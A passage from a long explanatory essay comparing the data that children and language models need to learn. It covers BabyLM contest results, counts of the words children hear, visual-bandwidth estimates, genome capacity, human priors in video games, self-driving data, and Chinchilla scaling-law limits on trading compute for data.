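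Warstadt and colleagues take a range of 2 million to 7 million words a year from these recordings. They multiply by 12 years to get 24 million to 84 million, then round up to 100 million. Their figure of under 100 million words by age 13 is therefore a loose upper bound.

The number of words children hear varies greatly between families. In Denver, the range within one standard deviation of the average was about 8,300 to 16,900 words a day. Recordings of another group of children, aged two to four, ranged from about 3,200 to 45,500. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gets 1,537 words an hour from hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children. At 12 waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by a child's third birthday.

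Patel puts a person's total at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Hearing 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day comes to 210 million words over 18 years, or about 280 million tokens. The hourly rate is believable, since averages ranged from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour in the earlier home studies that *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews. But 2,000 is nearly twice the Denver rate, and small children aren't awake for 16 hours a day. At the Denver rate, an 18-year-old would have heard about 83 million words.

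The Denver counts include speech that the child merely overheard, as long as it was close and clear. They leave out television, other children, adults talking over one another, and anything said after the 12 hours ended. They also leave out reading, which would add 44 million words for someone who read for an hour a day from age eight to 18 at 200 words a minute. The counts stop at age four, so every total for a teenager is based on the assumption that school and friends supply words at the rate parents did.

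These corrections matter for research on children, but they hardly affect the comparison with models. A child who heard 45,500 words a day, the most in any of these recordings, would hear about 200 million words in 12 years, only twice the BabyLM ceiling.

### A thousandfold or a millionfold

Training sets have grown far more than that. BERT, an early Google language model, learned from a little over 3 billion words. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 2 trillion tokens. The developers of recent open models disclose totals of about 15 trillion to 40 trillion. At three words to four tokens, the models read this many times as many words as a person hears:

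| Training set | Tokens | Person aged 3 (20 million words) | Person aged 12 (100 million words) | Person aged 18 (210 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4 billion | 150 | 30 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 75,000 | 15,000 | 7,000 |
| Recent open model, low end | 15 trillion | 560,000 | 110,000 | 54,000 |
| Recent open model, high end | 40 trillion | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 140,000 |

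By 2020, some models had been trained on a few hundred billion words, roughly a few thousand times what a 12-year-old has heard. Later models were trained on more text, and 40 trillion tokens is about 300,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard, or 1.5 million times what a three-year-old has heard.

Patel counts a person's words up to adulthood, which he puts at 200 million tokens, so he can't get a ratio of a million that way. Dividing 40 trillion by 200 million gives 200,000. A ratio close to a million would require a training set of nearly 200 trillion tokens, about five times the largest that open developers disclose. Companies with closed models generally don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't check whether any has trained on that much.

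Even an exact ratio would be hard to interpret. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens has read about tax law, organic chemistry and programming, in many languages. No 12-year-old knows all of this, and a company that wanted a model with only a 12-year-old's English could presumably train it on much less text. It would be fairer to compare how much data a child and a model each need to reach the same level of a given skill.

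### Grammar on a child's budget

Researchers have made this comparison for grammar in an annual contest, the BabyLM Challenge. Teams train models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, and the organisers test the models. For the first contest, in 2023, the organisers supplied a collection of text that was closer to a child's input in size than in content. Film subtitles made up almost a third of it and speech addressed to children only about 5 per cent, because less than 10 million words of such speech have been transcribed in the form the organisers needed. Thirty-one teams entered 162 models.

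The main grammar test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The winner of the 100-million-word division scored 85 per cent. The largest version of Llama 2, which was trained on some 15,000 times as many words, scored 84 per cent. The winning team's design still scored 80 per cent when trained on only 10 million words. People score about three points more than the best entry.

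The winner also did better than Llama 2 on a test of what models learn from ambiguous examples. The organisers trained each model to sort sentences into two groups. In one case, for instance, every sentence in the first group contained both an adjective and the word "the", and no sentence in the second contained either. They then had the model sort sentences that contained only one of the two. On a scale from −1, for a model that always follows the superficial rule (here, the word "the"), to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule (here, the adjective), the winner scored 0.47 and Llama 2 0.26.

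Two features of the contest made the small models look better. The organisers dropped test sentences containing words that were rare in the training text, so a limited vocabulary mattered little. Teams could also train a model on its 100 million words as many times as they liked, whereas no child hears the same conversation dozens of times. On tasks such as answering questions about a passage, the small models needed extra training on examples of each task. Without it, the organisers' own baseline models did no better than chance.

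Later contests showed the same split between grammar and everything else. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the winning model, GPT-BERT, scored 86.1 per cent on grammar, within 2.5 points of the human score. But on a test of everyday knowledge, which involves telling plausible events from implausible ones, the best entry scored 58.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

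*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that limited rereading. Models in the 100-million-word division could process at most a billion words, or ten passes through the full collection. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT under this rule as a baseline, and no entry in that division beat it. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word division, the best entry was ahead of GPT-BERT by one point. An award-winning paper at the accompanying workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer, and found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

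*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 contest, the fourth, would add a division for English, Dutch and Chinese to the usual two. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the contest's official tests, which include grammar, world knowledge, how closely a model's difficulty with a text matches the time people take to read it, and whether the model learns words in the order children do. According to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), 18 teams reached the final stage of a separate contest in Chinese, which had a division testing knowledge of Chinese characters.

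### Whether children simply get better data

Parents repeat themselves, speak in short sentences and talk about what is in front of the child. If this makes their speech unusually good teaching material, models might need more words than children only because the text they train on is worse. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* by training the same model, the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), separately on five different collections of about 29 million words each.

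A model trained on speech recorded in conversations with children scored 78.3 per cent on grammar, about the same as with Wikipedia (78.2) or conversations generated by GPT-4 (78.5). Training on film subtitles raised the score to 81.0, and the BabyLM mixture gave the highest, 82.9. To test word meaning, the researchers compared the model's similarity scores for pairs of words with people's ratings. The model trained on speech to children had the lowest correlation, 0.24, against 0.42 for the BabyLM mixture.

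The order of the material made little difference either. The researchers trained models on the conversations from youngest child to oldest, from oldest to youngest, and in random order. Grammar scores were 75.6, 77.6 and 76.9 per cent respectively, differences small enough to be chance. Many BabyLM teams had also tried training models on simple material before hard material, mostly with little success. Feng and colleagues conclude that children probably have a more efficient way of learning rather than better text to learn from. Their experiments support this for text, but a transcript leaves out what the child was looking at and what happened when the child answered.

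In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) looked at what individual children hear. They trained a separate model for each of 20 families on transcripts of home videos, filmed from the point of view of children aged six months to three years. The largest family supplied about 725,000 tokens and the smallest about 1,000. Models with the GPT-2 design trained on one family averaged 55 per cent on grammar, barely above chance. A model trained on all the families together, with 2.8 million tokens, scored 67 per cent.

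These models were trained on much less language than the children heard. At Frank's rate, the average family's 142,000 tokens are about a week of speech for one child, and the tokens from all 20 families together are less than half a year. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model could learn from everything one child hears. Combined with the 2024 experiments, they form a rough curve for grammar, in which a model of the same size scored 55 per cent after a week's worth of speech, 67 per cent after a few months' worth and 78 per cent after about three and a half years' worth.

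By contrast, world knowledge scores stayed at 50 per cent no matter how much family speech the models were trained on, and the match with people's judgements of word meaning rose only from 0.05 to 0.15. Scores on all four tests improved when the researchers instead used up to 200 million words of invented dialogue. They suggest that talk at home may cover too little of the world, and that books and outings supply the rest. Combining speech from different families didn't reliably help when the total amount stayed the same, although models learned noticeably more from some families' speech than from a similar amount of others'.

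### Children speed up

Frank's August 2026 study compares how children and models change as they learn. He used checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children in the United States, Norway and Japan had marked the words their child could say. Each family had filled in the checklist at least three times when the child was between eight months and three years old.

In Frank's model, each word has a difficulty, each child has a level of efficiency, and the odds that a child says a word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If κ is 1, every hour of speech adds the same amount to the odds, so a child who has heard twice as much has twice the odds. If κ is larger than 1, later hours add more than earlier ones. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the group of children.

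These exponents are very large. Suppose an 18-month-old has a 9 per cent chance of saying a certain word, or odds of one to ten. At 27 months the child is 1.5 times as old. If κ were 1, the odds would also be multiplied by 1.5, and the chance would be 13 per cent. If κ were 11.5, the value for the largest American group, the odds would be multiplied by about a hundred, and the chance would be 91 per cent. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

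To get the same measure for models, Frank trained GPT-2 on 24 million words of conversations with children, roughly three years of input, and tracked how quickly each word became predictable. The values clustered around 1, meaning no acceleration. Because this model had been trained on the same text many times over, he also trained 180 new models on amounts from half a million words to 24 million, and again found no acceleration. Across that range, each doubling of the text removed the same share, about a fifth, of the error that more text could still remove.

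One objection is that saying a word is different from predicting it. Frank partly answers this by fitting the type of curve used for the models to the children's data, and still gets values of about 8 and 10 for two of the American groups. Parents talking more as children get older doesn't explain the acceleration, since recordings from four other projects show no significant change with age in how much children hear.

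The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. Toddlers' memories improve, they process speech faster, and they use words they know to work out the meaning of new ones. They also get better at talking, so a parent may tick a word that the child had understood for months. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a growing brain, and some from making better use of what the child has already learned. A company would like to copy the second, but Frank's data can't separate the two. His models had 124 million parameters and were trained on three years' worth of text, so they can't show whether a much larger model, after trillions of tokens, still learns each new word as slowly as it learned its first.

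### From grammar to research

In a fair comparison, the gap in grammar looks small. A model trained on 100 million words scores within a few points of adults on the usual test, though a child has good grammar long before hearing that many words, and hears them only once. The gap in vocabulary widens as the child gets older, at least up to age three. Nobody has found how much text a model needs to match a child's everyday knowledge, because models trained on as many words as a child hears have barely started to learn it.

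One likely reason is that some lessons come up far more often than others. Almost every sentence gives an example of subject-verb agreement, so 100 million words contain millions of examples. An explanation of why a particular kind of training run fails may appear in only a few documents on the whole internet. A learner that needs many examples can therefore become good at grammar from a small amount of text but need an enormous amount to learn what researchers know.

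This means we can't assume that a ratio from language learning also holds for research. To measure the gap for research, somebody would have to train a model on the few hundred million words that a scientist has heard and read, then see how much research it could do. Professional reading adds little to that total, since 2,000 papers of 8,000 words each come to 16 million words. But BabyLM models can't answer questions about a passage without extra training, so testing them on research would show only that they fail. All the models that do useful research were trained on vastly more text, and nobody knows how much of it they needed to do that research.

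The organisers of the third BabyLM contest, Charpentier and colleagues, had hoped to drop the extra training and put the instructions and examples in the model's context instead. They found that their models had been trained on too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the internal mechanism this ability depends on develops only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times the larger BabyLM budget, but a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on. So a huge training set is useful to a company partly because it gives the model the ability to learn from a few examples at all.

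## Whether the senses and evolution explain the gap

Word counts leave out most of what a child takes in, and everything the child inherited. Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that unfair comparisons of this kind account for most of the apparent gap between people and models. A language model starts training with random parameters, while a 12-year-old has a brain shaped by evolution and 12 years of looking at things, touching them and moving around. Knoche describes the 30 hours a person spends learning to drive as fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a narrower task) after about two decades of pretraining.

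His example of how earlier experience helps is the word "zebra". A child who hears it while looking at a zebra can already tell animals from other things and see the stripes, so the child only has to connect the word to something familiar. A model that learns only from text has to work out what "zebra" means from the words that tend to appear near it. If this is right, children need few examples of a word because they have already had a lot of data that nobody counted.

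### How much a child sees

The best-known estimate of that uncounted data comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Meta and is now at AMI Labs. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, started from the two optic nerves, which have about 2 million fibres that each carry about 10 bytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and so takes in about 1,150 trillion bytes. He put a language model's training text at 20 trillion bytes (10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each), which is less than a fiftieth as much. At 20 million bytes a second, the child passes the model after about 300 waking hours. In an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

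Ten bytes a second per fibre is much too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded the signals leaving guinea pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes. They repeated each film dozens of times to separate a cell's response to the film from random variation. Cells of the seven types they studied sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average, which is less than two bytes. The whole retina, with about 100,000 fibres, sent about 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about ten times as many fibres, so it would send nearly 9 million. The true figure is probably lower, because this total treats every cell as independent and neighbouring cells partly repeat each other. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar rate for awake mice, about 7.5 bits a second per cell.

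In later slides, LeCun (2025) lowered his figure to 1 byte per fibre per second and assumed a larger training set, of 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. He used the same numbers in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026). With these numbers, the child's data is about 1.2 times the language model's, down from more than 50 times, but LeCun still concludes in both sets of slides that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model.

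Knoche uses the rate that Koch and colleagues measured to estimate how much data a child has seen by age 12. He adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene. For text, he uses the 40 trillion tokens of the largest open training sets, which take up 80 trillion bytes, about a quarter of what the child has seen. But English is very predictable, and he estimates that each token holds only about 4 bits of information. That reduces the text to 20 trillion bytes, a fifteenth of what the child has seen.

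| | LeCun, 2024 | LeCun, 2026 | Knoche, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of child | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Waking hours | 16,000 | 16,000 | 56,000 |
| Fibres counted | 2 million | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| Rate per fibre | 80 bits/s | 8 bits/s | 10 bits/s |
| Visual data (trillion bytes) | 1,150 | 110 | 300 |
| Training text (trillion bytes) | 20 | 90 | 20 (information content) |
| Child's lead | over 50 times | 1.2 times | 15 times |

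Even the lead of 15 overstates the child's advantage. It compares text with all the predictable parts removed to visual data that only the retina has compressed. That visual data can still be repetitive, since a child may look at the same kitchen for hours.

Counting in tokens gives another answer. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts everything a person senses before adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below the size of a current training set. Knoche thinks the total for a 12-year-old plausibly matches or exceeds that size. A hundred billion tokens spread over 18 years of waking life is about 260 a second. Reaching 40 trillion would take about 100,000 a second. Nobody knows which rate is closer to what a child learns from.

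Byrnes points out that a fair comparison would also include the pictures and video that models train on. Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun credits this line of models with some common sense, but in the same lecture he complains that no robot can clear a dinner table nearly as well as a ten-year-old. Evidently, a lot of visual data is not enough. The child's data may be more useful because the child decides where to look and can pick things up.

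### How little of it reaches behaviour

These totals measure what leaves the eye. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much of it people can use. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because the next letter in English is easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. A champion who memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits a second. Other activities ranged from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to about 40 for speech and fast reading. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

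At 10 bits a second, a child would absorb 2 billion bits over Knoche's 200 million waking seconds. The training text, at 160 trillion bits, would be 80,000 times as large, which reverses the comparison between the two. Zheng and Meister calculate that even someone who absorbed information at this rate day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

The rate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it matters which key a typist presses but not how hard. The brain might still learn from sights that have no effect on what a person does or can remember. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The experience rewired part of the kittens' visual cortex, but it taught them only that lines fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, or roughly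 2 bits of information. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle bypass the limit, but say nobody has proposed a convincing way it could.

Children surely need more than a few bits to learn how liquids pour or what people do when they are angry, so the kittens are a poor guide to the other things children learn by looking. The calculation also concerns how much a learner keeps, whereas sample efficiency depends on how much it needs to see. A kitten may need to see stripes for weeks to learn its 2 bits, and a language model also keeps only part of what it reads. Zheng and Meister's work is a good reason not to count all 300 trillion bytes as useful for learning, but it can't be used to work out how many were.

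### People born without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Patel both argue from the abilities of blind people that the sheer volume of sensory data does not explain human intelligence. Byrnes estimates from memory that sight supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, yet he says that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens he assumes for a hearing adult. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a more qualified claim, that deaf and blind people are much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

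The argument depends heavily on the claim that sight supplies 99 per cent of the data. If it does, a blind 12-year-old has received at most 3 trillion bytes, about a seventh of the information in a large training set. But Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together supply as much data as sight. These two estimates of how much data a blind child receives differ a hundredfold, and neither is based on measurements of the other senses. Byrnes and Patel also cite no studies of blind or deafblind people. Patel's point about deaf people is weaker still, because sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child whose family signs may take in as much language as a hearing child.

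The senses might also overlap in what they teach. A child can learn by touch that objects have edges, stay where people put them and fall when dropped. If a fairly small amount of data from any sense is enough to learn this, the example of blind people doesn't undermine Knoche's zebra argument, in which words attach to things the child already knows about, but it remains a serious problem for LeCun's argument from the number of bytes.

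Children, whether or not they can see, can also choose their data by exploring and asking about whatever puzzles them. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers whether this could explain the entire gap, since a learner that picks its own examples can in theory need far fewer of them. But the essay notes that the examples children actually choose don't look very impressive. A commenter on Knoche's post expects models to gain the same advantage as companies shift towards training them on their own attempts, with feedback on their mistakes.

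### What fits in a genome

Some people count evolution as a person's pretraining. Whatever evolution learned had to pass through the genome, which is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record. Zheng and Meister therefore put its capacity at no more than 0.8 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter.) By Patel's rough estimate, frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, which would take up 10,000 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Recording the strength of every synapse, or connection between neurons, in a human brain would take about 50,000 gigabytes.

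The genome could still hold instructions for building a brain and training it. Such instructions can be short because each one applies in many places. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, so a change to one gene can alter the wiring at thousands of points. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, also need fewer parameters because they reuse one small set across the whole picture. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the parameters it produces.

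Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good loss functions (the quantities that training tries to reduce). Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions mattered more. A language model's pretraining has one main goal, but a baby is born with hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in other people, which may steer it towards experiences worth learning from.

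Knoche finds the best evidence for this in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all, so a program that moves at random learns almost nothing. DeepMind's Agent57 was rewarded for reaching new situations as well as for scoring, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. Byrnes doubts that innate rewards explain much of the human advantage and attributes most of it to the brain's learning algorithm.

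Knoche doubts that the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections than the standard method for training large models. Neuroscientists have proposed several rules that real neurons could follow, but none of them works as well on computers. This is weak evidence, since the brain's actual rule may be better than any of these guesses.

If evolution gave people better rewards or a better learning algorithm, then people really are better learners, and evolution only explains why. Knoche agrees that citing evolution doesn't explain how people learn from less data. The difficulty of rediscovering what people inherited matters more for automated research. A reward for curiosity may take only a few lines of code. Knoche expects the more finely tuned drives to take a lot of computation to rediscover, because natural selection shaped them over hundreds of millions of years.

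### What players bring to a video game

Experience within a lifetime is easier to study, because an experimenter can change a task so that the experience no longer helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a browser game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). The player, who gets no instructions, has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers then changed the pictures, the controls or the direction of gravity, and gave each version to 120 new people.

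| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Sideways gravity, or reversed arrow keys | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of the objects and ladders | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
| As with the confusing empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
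| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the cues about objects masked together | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three times in the original, and moved almost at random. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program, on a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million moves whether or not the pictures made sense. People needed about 3,000 moves with the normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones, so removing the familiar cues cut their advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If removing the cues had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the full game, they would have needed about 33,000 moves, still about 120 times fewer than the program.

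A better way of learning doesn't have to explain all of that remainder. Players still knew that games have goals and that things fall, and counting the people who gave up would probably have raised the average. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program had a little built-in knowledge too. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional design relies on that similarity. Still, the experiment compares people with a program that had no earlier training, unlike a pretrained language model given a new task.

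### The teenager and the self-driving car

LeCun and Patel both give the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel says that even if you count the teenager's 16 years of life before the first lesson, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

Knoche's figures allow a rough check of Patel's claim. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Tesla's fleet therefore has about 3,700 times as much experience as the teenager, in line with Patel's claim, but Waymo's has only about 70 times as much. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and counting them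 would raise its ratio, while Tesla may learn little from most of its uneventful miles.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a few hours of lessons with a fleet's mileage is unfair. He claims that no existing algorithm could match the teenager given the same amount of data. Knoche replies that the car's computer is a large part of the problem. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while a brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Knoche gives a 60 per cent chance that a model needing over a thousand times as much memory could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving would be 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but only a fifth of the teenager's waking life.

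Nobody has shown an AI that learns to drive from as little data as a person does, even in a data centre, where it could drive in a simulator. The size of a car's computer can't explain that. Knoche concedes that researchers are still missing a few ideas about how to build such an AI. Byrnes rejects computer size as an explanation altogether, so the two disagree mainly about how much researchers are still missing.

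### The data a trained model still needs

Patel points out that a pretrained model still needs more data than a person to learn each new skill. Neither the senses nor evolution easily explains this. An adult learning a new programming language has the benefit of schooling, but the model has already been trained on most of the world's public code.

Knoche points out that trained models learn many small things quickly. They can pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow a project's conventions within a session. These are all examples of in-context learning. To teach models new kinds of work, companies still pay for large amounts of expert data and practice. They may be using more than they need, because a company that can cheaply generate a million practice problems has little reason to find out whether a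 thousand would be enough. Knoche says the same of pretraining, where adding text has usually been cheaper than getting more out of the text a company already has.

Trained models are cheap to copy, so he doesn't expect the gap to protect many jobs, even if models stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people. He makes an exception for work that changes faster than companies can train models for it and that would cost more to automate than it costs in wages. Frontier AI research may well change that fast, but it is much less likely to be too expensive to automate, because an AI company would gain faster progress as well as saving the researchers' salaries.

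## Whether more compute can replace data

AI companies can add computing power much faster than they can find new text. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Web text grows by only about 3 per cent a year, according to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If extra compute could make up for missing data, companies could close much of the gap between how much data models and people need to learn by buying more compute.

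### What a larger model can save

Estimates of this trade-off usually start from the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a DeepMind model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because what people write is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B are constants, and the exponents α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow. With the original exponents, doubling the model's size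 removes about 21 per cent of the size term, and doubling the data removes about 18 per cent of the data term.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel claims that by this law even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. He assumes that the original model was compute-optimal, meaning that it had the best balance of size and data for its compute. The result takes three steps to derive:

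1. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a model that is 1 per cent larger costs as much extra as 1 per cent more data. At the best balance, both changes lower the loss equally, since otherwise the company could gain by shifting compute from one to the other. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can be as large as both terms were before. If D′ is the smaller amount of data, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and the saving D/D′ is (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

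The data saving doesn't depend on A, B, E or the size of the original model. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents give a saving of 8.5 times. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the runs from a figure in the original paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents give a saving of 7.1 times. Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so by the corrected estimate an infinitely large version would still need almost 200 billion to match it.

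Fits to other data give similar answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) includes a fit for C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the law to a newer collection. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of model size and data depend on each other, whereas the Chinchilla law assumes they are independent. Their version of the law raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, which leaves the derivation unchanged.

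| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, public runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

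The ordinary Chinchilla law gives about 14 and 8 for the last two sets of runs, though it fits them less well. So Patel is right that the exact constants make little difference to his argument, which is about a gap of thousands to millions.

The starting point makes more difference. Companies often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, when the optimum is about 20. Under the 2024 refit, an infinitely large model could match one of these with about 1/180 of the data, though much of that saving comes from undoing the decision to keep the model small. By Patel's rough figures, the largest models have 5 trillion parameters and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is much nearer the optimum.

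The formula also describes only one family of models, trained in one way, on text that each model read once. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on balancing size and data, but an infinitely large model is about as far from that balance as possible. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the least data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter, out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula predicts. A model that keeps growing on a fixed amount of text eventually has that little data for its size too, so with ordinary training the real saving might be even smaller.

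### The brain as a very large network

By the original Chinchilla constants, making a compute-optimal model larger can cut its data needs by a factor of at most 8.5. This weakens some people's argument that the brain learns from little data because it is so large. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, 20 times as many as a frontier model has parameters. Making a compute-optimal model 20 times as large would cut its data needs by a factor of 4.5, and making it 1,000 times as large would cut them by a factor of 7.3. A synapse may be equivalent to many parameters, but the limit holds for a model of any size.

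The formula also gives an estimate for a brain-sized model trained on a person's data. Under the 2024 refit, an infinitely large model trained on Patel's 200 million tokens would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model trained on 1.4 billion tokens. The compute-optimal model would have about 55 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest GPT-2.

This is an enormous extrapolation, since a brain has about 500,000 synapses for every token a person takes in. Kim and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a test, because they also used 200 million tokens of web text. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven for each token. With the standard method, the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters because it overfitted, learning the details of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. They then increased weight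 decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and larger models did better again.

The researchers extrapolated this improvement to a model of infinite size, which would match the best that the standard method could do with 2.29 times as much data, or about 460 million tokens. The largest model they trained already matched the standard method's best with 2.09 times as much data.

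A larger network might still help if it learned in a different way. With the stronger weight decay, the exponent for model size was 1.02, three times the Chinchilla value, so the benefit of a larger network depends heavily on how developers train it. Evolution could add synapses but couldn't lengthen childhood very much, and it may have produced a learning method that suits a huge network with little data. If so, companies would have to find such a method before brain-sized models would help them much.

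### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to spend compute on scarce data is to train on it more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated text and compared them with models of the same size that read fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Later passes were worth less, and after four or five passes the repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average. Models trained on 300 tokens per parameter took about ten passes to reach that point.

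If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, training on a billion tokens five times is equivalent to training on three billion fresh tokens once. It takes two-thirds more compute, because the model processes five billion tokens instead of three billion.

When the amount of data is fixed, adding compute eventually stops helping. For a collection of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Within the range they studied, a larger model or more passes would increase the loss. Models trained on the same portion of text several times in a row also did much worse than models trained on the whole collection in each pass.

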